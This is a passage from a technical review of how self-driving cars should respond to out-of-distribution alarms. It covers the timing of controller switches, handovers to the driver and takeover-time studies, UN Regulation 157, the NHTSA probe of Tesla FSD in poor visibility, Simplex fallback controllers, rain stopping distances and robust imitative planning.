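$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{identify}} + t_{\text{choose}} + t_{\text{switch}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

Ramakrishna and colleagues say an autonomous system usually reads its sensors every 50 to 100 milliseconds, but their rain and brightness alarms took about a second. The car therefore makes 10 to 20 control decisions before it has any evidence about the cause of the shift.

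The car can act at once on what it knows or wait to identify the cause more accurately. In the worked example, acting at once with the conservative model leads to 28.5 crashes per million alarms, while waiting for a 90% accurate identification leads to 21.45 plus any harm during the wait. Waiting is worthwhile only if that harm is below about seven crashes per million alarms. A car can often do better by slowing down immediately and choosing the full response a second later. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h gives it two-thirds more time to cover the same distance. This is suitable for both rain and an unfamiliar road, provided that nobody is following too closely.

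Switching controllers also takes time. To save computing power, Luo and colleagues ran only one controller at a time, so the other had to run in the background for a while before it could take over. If the car was going too fast for the safety controller to handle, it also had to slow down first. Running both controllers all the time would shorten the delay but use more power.

Some responses stop being available as the situation worsens. Control engineers describe this with a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller can return the system to stable operation. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, calculate such regions during operation for several backup controllers and switch safely between those controllers. They tested the method on a mobile robot following a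 path, in simulation and on real hardware. A car could use the same idea to determine which responses it can still complete. If the conservative model cannot take a bend at the current speed, the car should rule out that model before comparing harms.

A car can also use the remaining distance to decide when to switch controllers. In a simulated case in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022), a following car keeps its normal controller through random failures until the gap to the car in front shrinks to a set limit, and then a safety controller slows it down. This avoids unnecessary switches, but the limit must leave enough room for the slowest step, and the case assumes that the safety controller never fails.

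### Switching back

A car needs a rule for returning to normal driving once the rain stops or the roadworks end. Luo and colleagues note that most simplex designs switch only from normal driving to a slow mode, which can leave the car in that mode long after the danger has passed. On their freeway track, the car took a median of 565 seconds with the one-way design and 362 seconds with a design that included planning for the switch back.

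Switching back from the safer controller too readily is also dangerous. With the centre camera blocked, the car that used only the current score to decide when to switch back failed in 33 runs, while the one that planned ahead failed in 6. The planner took 0.4 to 3 seconds to simulate possible changes in weather, traffic and sensor faults over the next three road segments, depending on how many futures it tried. That delay is acceptable while a safer controller is driving, but less so if the car has stopped in a live lane.

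Frequent switching adds its own risk. In the worked example, the expected harm is the same whether the conservative model or the driver has control when the probability of rain is two-thirds. If the estimated probability wavered between 60% and 70%, a car that always acted on the latest estimate would keep passing control back and forth to prevent at most three crashes per million alarms.

Counting the harm of each further switch prevents repeated switching. Suppose each switch adds five crashes per million. The conservative model then hands over to the driver only when the probability of rain falls below 56%, and the driver hands back only when that probability rises above 78%. Between those limits, the current driver or model stays in control. Engineers call this gap hysteresis, and they can add a minimum time between switches for the same purpose.

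Luo and colleagues penalise repeated switches only on the way back to the learned controller, so the penalty never delays a switch to safety. They also forbid switching back at junctions, on roundabouts and during lane changes. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system with a similar check. After a recovery manoeuvre, the system returns to normal control only if a newly proposed normal path passes its safety test. Otherwise, it plans another recovery. If no path passes, the car brakes, but the braking does not have to pass the same test. A last resort like this still needs its own row in the harm table.

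Another way to avoid abrupt changes is to blend the commands of two controllers, as *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes. This may smooth a change of speed, but it can fail for steering. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

### Doubtful, mixed and unknown causes

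The car can apply the rule without settling on one cause. If rain and a rural road are equally likely, the expected harm in the worked example is 37.5 for using the conservative model, 32.5 for stopping and 30 for handing over to the driver, so the car should hand over. Better evidence matters only when it could change the choice, which raising the probability of rain from 95% to 99% would not do.

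*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) handles uncertainty about another driver similarly. Its controller starts by assigning equal probabilities to the other driver being cautious or aggressive, updates them as the driver acts, and uses them to weight the predicted futures.

Two causes that are present together need their own column, unlike two causes that are equally likely. On a wet country lane, the conservative model faces both lost grip and unfamiliar junctions, so it may do more harm there than on a dry lane, and averaging the two single-cause columns would hide this. Seven shift factors have 127 possible combinations, too many to test equally well, so engineers would have to start with the common and the most dangerous ones. For the others, a car could use the worse single-cause figure for each response as a minimum. For the wet lane, this gives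 at least 60 for the conservative model, 40 for stopping and 30 for the driver.

Nobody can measure the harm a response would cause under a cause they have not thought of, but the rule can still show how much this gap matters. If the car assigns 80% probability to rain and 20% to "something else", the conservative model remains the best choice unless, under the unlisted cause, it would lead to over 40 more crashes per million alarms than stopping or over 60 more than handing over to the driver. If the probability of "something else" rises to 50%, those margins shrink to 10 and 15. As the unexplained share grows, the car should give less weight to how well a response suits rain and more to how few assumptions it requires about the scene. Stopping requires few, though one is that the car is in a tolerable place to stop.

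### If the harm figures are unknown

The most serious objection to the rule is that nobody has the numbers needed to apply it. At the rate of 3.5 alarms an hour from the earlier detector example, a car would have to drive for about 280,000 hours to produce a million alarms. Even then, the conservative model would have led to only about 15 crashes in rain, and a software update could make the count obsolete. Simulation is faster, but Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling seldom produces the rare combinations that cause failures in a mature system. They suggest searching for those combinations deliberately.

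Engineers do not need exact figures if plausible errors would not change the ranking of responses. In the worked example, the conservative model remains the best response to rain until its figure rises from 15 to 25, an increase of two-thirds. On the rural road, the driver's figure could be a third higher without changing the choice. More testing would be worthwhile where a plausible error would change the response.

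If the figures are too uncertain for that, engineers can work with ranges. Suppose that in rain the conservative model leads to 10 to 35 crashes per million alarms and stopping leads to 20 to 30. The conservative model has the lower midpoint, at 22.5 against 25, but engineers using a worst-case rule would compare the upper limits and choose stopping. This rule limits the harm if the true figure is near the top of its range, but it favours whichever response has the most data, even when another is probably safer.

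Engineers can also ignore the probabilities of the causes and choose the response with the lowest worst-case figure. In the original table, the highest figure is 80 for continuing, 60 for the conservative model, 40 for stopping and 30 for handing over to the driver. The car would therefore hand over after every alarm, with 30 crashes per million instead of 28.5. That increase is small, but with a longer list, one very rare cause could determine the response to every alarm. This approach therefore suits a short list of plausible causes better than a long list of conceivable ones.

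Fallbacks can also be sorted into coarse categories. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes four qualitative classes for how robust and reliable a fallback is, modelled on the controllability classes in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard. Classes are easier to justify than crash rates and are enough when one fallback is clearly better. They are too coarse for choosing between two fallbacks in the same class, or for judging whether a slightly better fallback is worth a risky transition.

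The 2022 advice for rural roads can be read as a bound on expected harm. If nobody has analysed the hazards there, engineers have no basis for assigning a low harm figure to any automated response, so they should assume a high one. The driver then looks like the better option, but only if someone has measured how drivers perform when a car suddenly hands them control. Without that measurement, engineers should assume a high harm figure for the driver too.

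## Handing control to the driver

Handing control to the driver can help when an input is unfamiliar to the model, because a licensed driver can cope with many roads and situations absent from the model's training data. But the driver may be reading a message when the alarm sounds, and fog that obscures the camera's view may also keep the driver from seeing the road.

After an alarm inside the car, the driver receives a takeover request, which is a sound, vibration or message asking them to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driver must then perceive the signal, make sense of it, choose a response, move hands and feet into position, and act. Researchers may time the first glance, the return of the eyes to the road, the grip on the wheel or the first real input. "Takeover time" usually means the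 interval from the request to the first braking, steering or button press. If there is no request, the interval starts at the event that requires a takeover, such as a car braking ahead. In both cases it ends when the driver first acts, which may be well before they have full control.

### Time to the first response

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the faster experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, they took about 20 seconds of a 60-second countdown.

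To find out what causes such differences, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device instead of having free hands | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
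| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| A request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation, and sound or vibration are less reliable than the others because each comes from five or fewer experiments.

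The first row is easy to misread. Drivers with a long warning respond later because they have more time, which they use to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. A fast takeover may be a sign of danger, since people react fastest when a collision is close. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise engineers to give drivers more time instead of trying to make them respond sooner.

The practice effect suggests that the average is too optimistic for ordinary use. In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant went through several conditions, and people were about a second faster the second time. An owner who has not had a takeover request in months is closer to a first-time participant. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. However, people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less urgency, and only five of the experiments used a real car.

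### The slow drivers

Crashes depend on the slowest responses, and an average hides them. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, and that the mean in a typical experiment was 1.123 times the median, because a few people took much longer than the rest. These figures allow a rough estimate of how many drivers would respond too late. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), the share who have not responded after $b$ seconds is

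$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln b - \ln m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $m$ is the median, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a mean-to-median ratio of 1.123 gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.48. The averages come from the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to all 129 experiments. In an urgent situation, it predicts 2.15 seconds for a driver with free hands who is looking at a screen on an empty road, and about 3.25 seconds for one who is holding a device in traffic.

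| Warning | Distance at 100 km/h | Late, free hands and empty road | Late, device in hand and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | 18% | 47% |
| 5 s | 139 m | 2% | 13% |
| 7 s | 194 m | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10 s | 278 m | 0.2% | 2% |

The last row accounts for drivers who take longer because the situation is less urgent. All these percentages describe people who were awake and taking part in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot be used to determine how likely a crash is or how much warning is safe, partly because a crash may involve an extreme case such as a sleeping driver. The table is more useful for comparing drivers than for setting a limit. For example, it shows that holding a phone reduces safety as much as losing a couple of seconds of warning.

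### Time to drive well

Zhang and colleagues measured only when drivers touched the wheel, not how safely they drove afterwards. But they cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a demanding task responded quickly and dangerously, braking or steering severely. One of these, by Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), compared warnings of five and seven seconds in a simulator. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner but generally drove worse.

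In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) followed drivers for longer after the handover. In their simulator, the automation switched itself off either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road for some time. Drivers steered more steadily when they could predict the handover. In both cases, however, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, during which a car at 100 km/h travels roughly a kilometre.

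During those 40 seconds, a driver who wanders slightly within the lane can still brake for an obstacle, and on an empty, straight road the wandering may do no harm. On a bend in heavy rain, the same steering corrections could use up the tires' remaining grip. The harm of a handover therefore depends on the cause of the alarm as well as on the driver, and the harm figure should cover at least the first minute after the handover.

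Reviewers have tried to derive a minimum warning time from such results. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, while Walch and colleagues (2017) judged ten seconds adequate. Both figures are for successful takeovers in scenarios that researchers chose, usually an obstacle in the lane in good visibility.

### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

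UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems to give the driver time to take over. These systems drive in a motorway lane at Level 3 and let the driver look away. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. It calls a takeover request a transition demand. After issuing the demand, the system must keep driving and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. The system may start the manoeuvre at once if it or the vehicle has a severe failure.

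The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It must detect at least two kinds of evidence, such as steering input, blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect, it issues a transition demand. This check is better at detecting a sleeping driver than an inattentive one, since a person absorbed in a film also blinks and moves.

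The ten seconds are useful only if the system can drive safely for that long. A car covers 167 metres in ten seconds at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If it is approaching the end of the motorway, the map can provide that much notice, and the model is still driving in conditions like those it was trained on. If the car has just entered a fog bank, the system must drive for those ten seconds in the conditions that set off the alarm. Ten seconds' notice therefore suits causes that the car can predict or that build up slowly.

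Systems of this kind tend to exclude bad weather. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles authorised Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 motorway system, in 2023, the permit excluded heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Such limits keep a system from driving in conditions it cannot handle, but they also concentrate handovers at the onset of bad weather, when drivers have the least time to adjust and the worst view. Requesting a takeover when the forecast or the wipers first indicate rain would avoid some of this problem. Drivers would also gain the half-second that comes from anticipating a request, since worsening weather was one of the cues in those experiments.

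### Which causes spare the driver's senses

Even a perfect transition leaves the driver facing whatever caused the alarm. The following assessments are inferences from how people and sensors perceive the road, and the answer for a given car depends on its equipment:

| Cause | Effect on the driver | Is the driver likely to be better placed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fog or heavy rain | Shortens the view, much as it does for a camera | Doubtful, and less likely if the car has radar |
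| Low sun | Dazzles, though a visor helps | Sometimes |
| Darkness | Makes pedestrians hard to see | Depends on the car's sensors |
| Slippery road | Often noticeable only after the car slips | Depends on the driver's skill and the car's speed |
| Dirty lens or failed camera | None, if the windscreen is clear | Yes |
| Unfamiliar road layout | Little, and the driver may know the road | Yes |
| Odd object in the lane | Little, since people can usually tell what it is | Yes, if there is time |

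Fog reduces the time available for a handover by limiting how far ahead the driver can see. If the driver can see 100 metres, a stationary vehicle comes into view 3.6 seconds before a car at 100 km/h would hit it. By the rough estimate above, about a third of drivers with a device in hand would not have touched the controls by then, let alone stopped. A handover in response to the vehicle would come too late, so the car has to respond to the fog itself. At 50 km/h the car would take 7.2 seconds to cover the same distance, which is one reason to slow down before asking for help.

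Sikar and Garcez would have a car stop or give up control once its images become too bright. Whether the driver is a good fallback depends on the cause of the brightness. If the camera's exposure control has failed, the driver still has a normal view and can be a good fallback. If the car is driving into a low sun, the driver is less reliable because the same glare is in their eyes.

Experimental evidence supports the concern about weather. Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Investigation of older driver's takeover performance in highly automated vehicles in adverse weather conditions*, had older and younger drivers take over control in a simulator in clear weather, rain, snow and fog. Adverse weather, especially snow and fog, made their takeovers slower and worse. To choose a response, however, engineers would have to compare drivers in fog with the automated system in the same fog, and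 the study did not measure the system's performance.

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, compared about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving to about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In most comparable situations, the automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash. The exceptions were dawn and dusk, when their odds were 5.25 times as high, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as high. Taken at face value, these results would favour the human driver at dawn and dusk and on turns, and the system in most other conditions.

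The comparison cannot support such a strong conclusion, because it counts only crashes and lacks the distance each kind of vehicle drove in each condition. Suppose automated and human-driven cars were equally safe at all hours, but automated cars did 20% of their driving at dawn and dusk and human-driven cars did 5%. The odds that a crash happened at twilight would be 0.25 for automated cars and 0.053 for human-driven cars, a ratio of almost five with no difference in safety. The real shares may be much closer, but the example shows how much exposure alone could change the result. Companies also have to report minor crashes of automated test vehicles that two ordinary drivers might settle between themselves.

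The human drivers in such records had also been driving all along and had already adjusted to the dusk or the rain, whereas a driver who takes over has to adjust within seconds. Their performance in a given condition is therefore an upper limit on what a handover can achieve in that condition.

### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

All of this assumes that the car detects the problem and alerts the driver to take over. A US investigation of Tesla concerns what happens if it does not. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view has degraded.

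The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026). In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA alleges that the software fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

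NHTSA counts nine crashes, one of them fatal. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the agency is examining six more that may be related. In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA concluded that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

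These findings concern individual crashes, and NHTSA has not determined that the vehicles have a safety defect. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency's letter to Tesla dated 2 July, still refers to a "potential failure" to alert the driver in time. The count of nine may be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

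Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla has also claimed publicly that a newer method of processing camera data eliminates the degradation from glare. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the detection update or which vehicles had it.

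In its July letter, NHTSA requests an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). Until the contents are public, the title is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers believed. Radar would matter for handovers because it can detect a vehicle that neither the camera nor the driver can see. Without radar, fog and glare can simultaneously disable the system and the driver who is meant to take over from it.

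According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, NHTSA also asked in the letter about a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the report is right, the change conflicts with evidence from takeover experiments, in which drivers responded about 1.4 seconds later to a purely visual signal than to a sound. At 100 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in that time. The delay might be shorter for drivers who are already watching the road, as FSD requires.

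The same report describes an engineering analysis as the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pursues a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time for some of them. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, still describes the case as an engineering analysis.

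An earlier alert might not have prevented the nine crashes. We cannot tell from NHTSA's summary whether the drivers were watching the road or, if they were, whether they could have seen the vehicle ahead. A warning would have helped a driver who had looked away. A driver dazzled by the sun would have learned only that the camera was dazzled too, and slowing the car would have helped that driver more than handing over control at speed.

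A supervised system also cannot count on an attentive driver. In another letter from the investigation, NHTSA objected to a Tesla feature that could encourage drowsy or impaired drivers to use FSD, even though Tesla's manuals require attention at all times. The crash in October 2026 may be an example of this danger. A Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California, past cones and flares, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the driver said he had been asleep with FSD on, but that investigators had not confirmed the system was active.

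### When a handover lowers risk

Driver awareness matters as much on a rural road as it does in rain, where Rahiminasab and colleagues made their advice depend on whether the driver is "unaware". The two cases differ in how much notice the car can give and what the driver can see after the handover.

The change to a rural road is close to the best case for a handover. The car's map shows the edge of town well in advance, so a request one minute ahead gives the driver 830 metres at 50 km/h to look up, take the wheel and settle into steering while the model is still on streets like those in its training data. The driver can see clearly and may have years of experience on such roads. The car should base the request on the map, because an image-based alarm would come only after the road had changed, when most of the advance warning would be lost.

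An unfamiliar object in the lane does not impair the driver's senses, but it leaves little time to respond. The order of braking and handover therefore matters more than the choice between them. The car can brake first, then hand over at low speed or at a standstill, so that the driver has time to identify the object, such as an overturned trailer, and find a way past it. This requires that the system can brake safely for something it does not recognise and that the traffic behind can stop too.

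In fog, glare or heavy rain, a handover lowers risk only if the driver is already attentive and either can see more than the sensors detect or will drive more cautiously than the system would. A driver who has watched the rain grow heavier for ten minutes may meet these conditions, but one who has been looking at a phone probably does not. In that case, the car should slow down while it still has control. If it is safe at the lower speed, it can keep driving and give the driver as long as the weather allows to take over. Otherwise, it needs a fallback that does not depend on the driver, because ten seconds of warning will not make it safe.

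## Switching to a more conservative driving model

A second driving model can take over within a fraction of a second, even if no one is paying attention, so it is an obvious candidate when fog or heavy rain makes the driver a poor fallback. Switching lowers risk only if the second model drives better than the first in the changed conditions and takes over early enough to prevent a crash. Control engineers have worked on both requirements since the 1990s through the Simplex architecture, which Luo and colleagues built on for their tests in CARLA.

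### The two-controller design

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to install new control software in a running factory. Many plants kept outdated programs because an error in a new version could halt production. The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority, but every copy contains the same design errors. Majority voting also makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old version outvotes the new one, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version brings the system down.

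Sha and colleagues instead combined programs that behave differently but meet the same safety requirements. One of their comparisons is the oxygen mask on an airliner, which can keep passengers alive in place of the pressurised air system. Similarly, a conservative driving model gives a worse ride than the main one but is good enough to prevent harm.

The design has three parts, and engineers have to show something different about each:

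| Part | Task | What engineers must show |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Drive well in ordinary conditions | Nothing about safety |
| Trusted controller | Keep the vehicle safe after a switch | It works from every state in a defined set |
| Switching rule | Decide which controller drives | It switches before the vehicle leaves that set |

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set in two stages. Admissible states are those that satisfy all the safety constraints. Recoverable states are the admissible ones from which the trusted controller can keep the vehicle in recoverable states from then on. A car travelling at 25 m/s, ten metres behind a stationary lorry, is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no controller can stop the car in time. The switching rule therefore has to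 act at the edge of the recoverable set, or slightly inside it. A common method is to shrink the set by the furthest the vehicle's state can move between two decisions.

According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the rule may also return control to the main controller once the system is safe and stable.

Because nobody has to prove anything about the main controller, the design suits learned driving models, which are hard to verify. Safety depends on the other two parts instead, and engineers disagree about how much verification they need. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that requires thorough verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, and another that assumes nothing about the backup controller. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) support the second school in *The Black-Box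 Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, where they prove that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the backup controller. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

A conservative driving model may itself be a neural network. Jäger and colleagues warn that checking a network's commands during operation may take too long on a small onboard computer. A learned fallback is therefore an option only if the car can check the fallback's plans before acting on them.

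The usual switching rule depends on the vehicle's state, such as its speed and position. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a second trigger based on an uncertainty monitor. In a car, an OOD alarm could serve as this trigger. The car would then switch when it enters unfamiliar conditions, even if its speed and position still look safe.

### How far to slow down in rain

The simplest conservative change is a lower speed, and for lost grip engineers can calculate how much lower. A car at speed $v$ travels for a reaction time $t$ before it brakes, and then needs a braking distance that depends on the friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyre and road:

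$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Suppose that the car reacts in half a second and that $\mu$ is 0.7 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one. Solving the equation for $v$ gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within a distance $d$:

$$v = \mu g\left(\sqrt{t^2 + \frac{2d}{\mu g}} - t\right)$$

| Situation | Speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 58 m |
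| Wet road, same speed | 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 92 m |
| Wet road, same stopping distance as in the dry | 19.5 m/s (70 km/h) | 58 m |
| Wet road, 40 m of sight | 15.9 m/s (57 km/h) | 40 m |

A car that stays at 25 m/s on a wet road and sees a stationary vehicle 58 m ahead will hit it at about 16 m/s (59 km/h). Driving at 19.5 m/s instead avoids the crash, but only if the car can see 58 m ahead. If rain also cuts visibility to 40 m, the car must slow down further.

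Grip also affects the switching rule. When a car is approaching a stationary obstacle, its state is recoverable if the gap is longer than the stopping distance. A gap of 60 m at 25 m/s is recoverable on a dry road but not on a wet one. If the rule assumes dry grip on a wet road, it will switch to the trusted controller too late for braking to prevent a collision. The car therefore has to identify lost grip to switch on time, even if it has only one fallback.

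The switching gap also needs a margin for the time between decisions. If the car decides ten times a second, it covers about 2 m between decisions at 19.5 m/s. If the main controller may also accelerate at 3 m/s² during that tenth of a second, the stopping distance grows by another 1.6 m. The rule should then switch at a gap of about 62 m instead of 58 m.

In *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft, Guo (2025) builds a speed controller on this comparison. Guo measures how far away a camera-based detector finds objects in simulated rain, fog and darkness, and simulates braking on different slopes and surfaces. If the braking distance is shorter than the detection distance, Guo counts the car as within its ODD. Guo then trains the controller with rewards for higher speeds when conditions are safe and penalties for collisions. Guo makes a good case for measuring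 both distances, since without them a car that simply slows down in bad weather may slow too little or too much.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. A car that slows to 19.5 m/s because it assumes a $\mu$ of 0.4 needs 74 m to stop if the true value is 0.3. On a 6% downhill slope, it needs about 66 m even if $\mu$ is 0.4. If the car takes a second longer to react, perhaps because its perception is degraded, the safe speed for 40 m of sight falls from 15.9 to 12.8 m/s.

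Slowing down does not fix the car's perception, so the 40 m must be the distance at which the detector reliably finds the obstacle. This may be much shorter than the distance at which a person would see it. If the detector finds a pedestrian in dark clothing only at 15 m, the safe speed on the wet road is about 9 m/s, or 33 km/h, and if it never finds the pedestrian, no speed is safe.

The formula doesn't cover every kind of crash either. It assumes a stationary obstacle ahead, so it doesn't protect against a lorry following too closely or a cyclist emerging from behind a van. Bends need a separate limit, because the highest speed at which a car can hold a given curve falls by about 24% when $\mu$ drops from 0.7 to 0.4. At an unfamiliar junction, a slow car can still turn into the wrong lane. A speed limit based on grip and sight distance is therefore a well-founded response to rain, but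 only part of a well-founded response to a new kind of road.

### Choosing the plan that no model rejects

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, tried to get cautious behaviour from learned models without a separate controller. Their method, robust imitative planning, uses several networks that have learned from the same expert drives:

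1. Before the car goes into use, engineers train each network on a different random sample of the drives. Given a scene $x$ and a planned path $y$, network $k$ estimates $q_k(y \mid x)$, the likelihood that an expert would choose that path.
2. On the road, all the networks score each candidate path.
3. Only the worst score counts. The car adds a term that favours paths towards its goal $\mathcal{G}$ and searches for the path with the best total:

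$$y^* = \arg\max_y \Big[\min_k \log q_k(y \mid x) + \log p(\mathcal{G} \mid y)\Big]$$

4. The car also measures how much the networks disagree about the chosen path, using the variance of their log scores. In an adaptive version of the method, a variance above a set threshold makes the car ask an expert what to do.

On familiar roads the networks should largely agree, because they have learned from similar examples. In an unfamiliar scene each one extrapolates in its own way, and some may strongly favour a disastrous path. Filos and colleagues illustrate this with three paths, of which the first two end in disaster:

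| | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Network 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A car using only the first network would take path 1, and a car using only the second would take path 2. The worst-score rule picks path 3, which no network scores below 0.3, although two of them score another path higher.

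To test the method, the researchers built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the models learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town, then drove through scenes unlike those in their training. Each route had ten trials, and a run counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an infraction:

| Scene type | Routes | One network | Several, best score counts | Several, average score | Several, worst score counts |
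|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 7 | 74% | 69% | 84% | 87% |
| Busy town | 11 | 47% | 51% | 65% | 63% |
| Hills | 4 | 70% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 5 | 20% | 6% | 38% | 42% |

The best-score column is a control. It also uses several networks, but rates each path by the highest score any of them gives it. Both cautious rules beat it in every type of scene, so the gain does not come merely from having more networks.

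The gains are also more certain than they look in the published results. Filos and colleagues report 97.5% success on hills, with what they call a standard error of 7.9 points. But 97.5% means one failure in 40 runs, and with four routes per trial, one failure gives a standard deviation between trials of 7.9 points. The standard error of the mean would be about a third of that. The main limitation is the small number of routes, since four simulated hills may not represent hills in general.

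In the busy town, a baseline model that received exact information from the simulator succeeded in 65% of runs, slightly more than either cautious rule. It succeeded in only 5% of runs on hills and none on roundabouts, so perfect information about the surroundings did not make it robust to new road shapes.

Even the better cautious rule failed in more than half of the roundabout runs. A plausible reason is that a hill mostly requires manoeuvres the networks learned in training, while a roundabout requires one that was absent from their training data. Choosing the least objectionable path helps only if the networks can recognise a good one. *Fail2Drive* found a similar pattern, with the largest losses where the car needed unfamiliar behaviour. None of the four scene types involves rain or lost grip, so these results are relevant to the part of the 2022 argument about unfamiliar roads, but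 not the part about rain.

Disagreement between the networks also gave some warning of crashes. For each method, the researchers took 50 scenes that led to a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier. The variance across networks was a useful detector, but a single network's likelihood was not. Four seconds is ample time for a second controller to take over, but some drivers holding a phone would not yet have touched the wheel.

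That is a problem for the adaptive version, which relies on an expert. In the experiments, the expert was again CARLA's autopilot, which is always available and responds without delay. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) includes this work among methods whose fallbacks are specific to one domain or "naively assumed to always be safe", such as a handover to a person.

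### Keeping a recovery plan available

Sinha and colleagues assume the opposite, that no fallback works everywhere. The delivery drone must not land on a busy road, so while its vision still works, it flies only where it would have a safe fallback if its vision failed.

The method uses a neural network to estimate the vehicle's full state from camera images, and other instruments to provide a few measurements that remain accurate if the network fails. A recovery set is a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe using those measurements alone. For the drone, one such set contains all the states in which it has landed away from the road.

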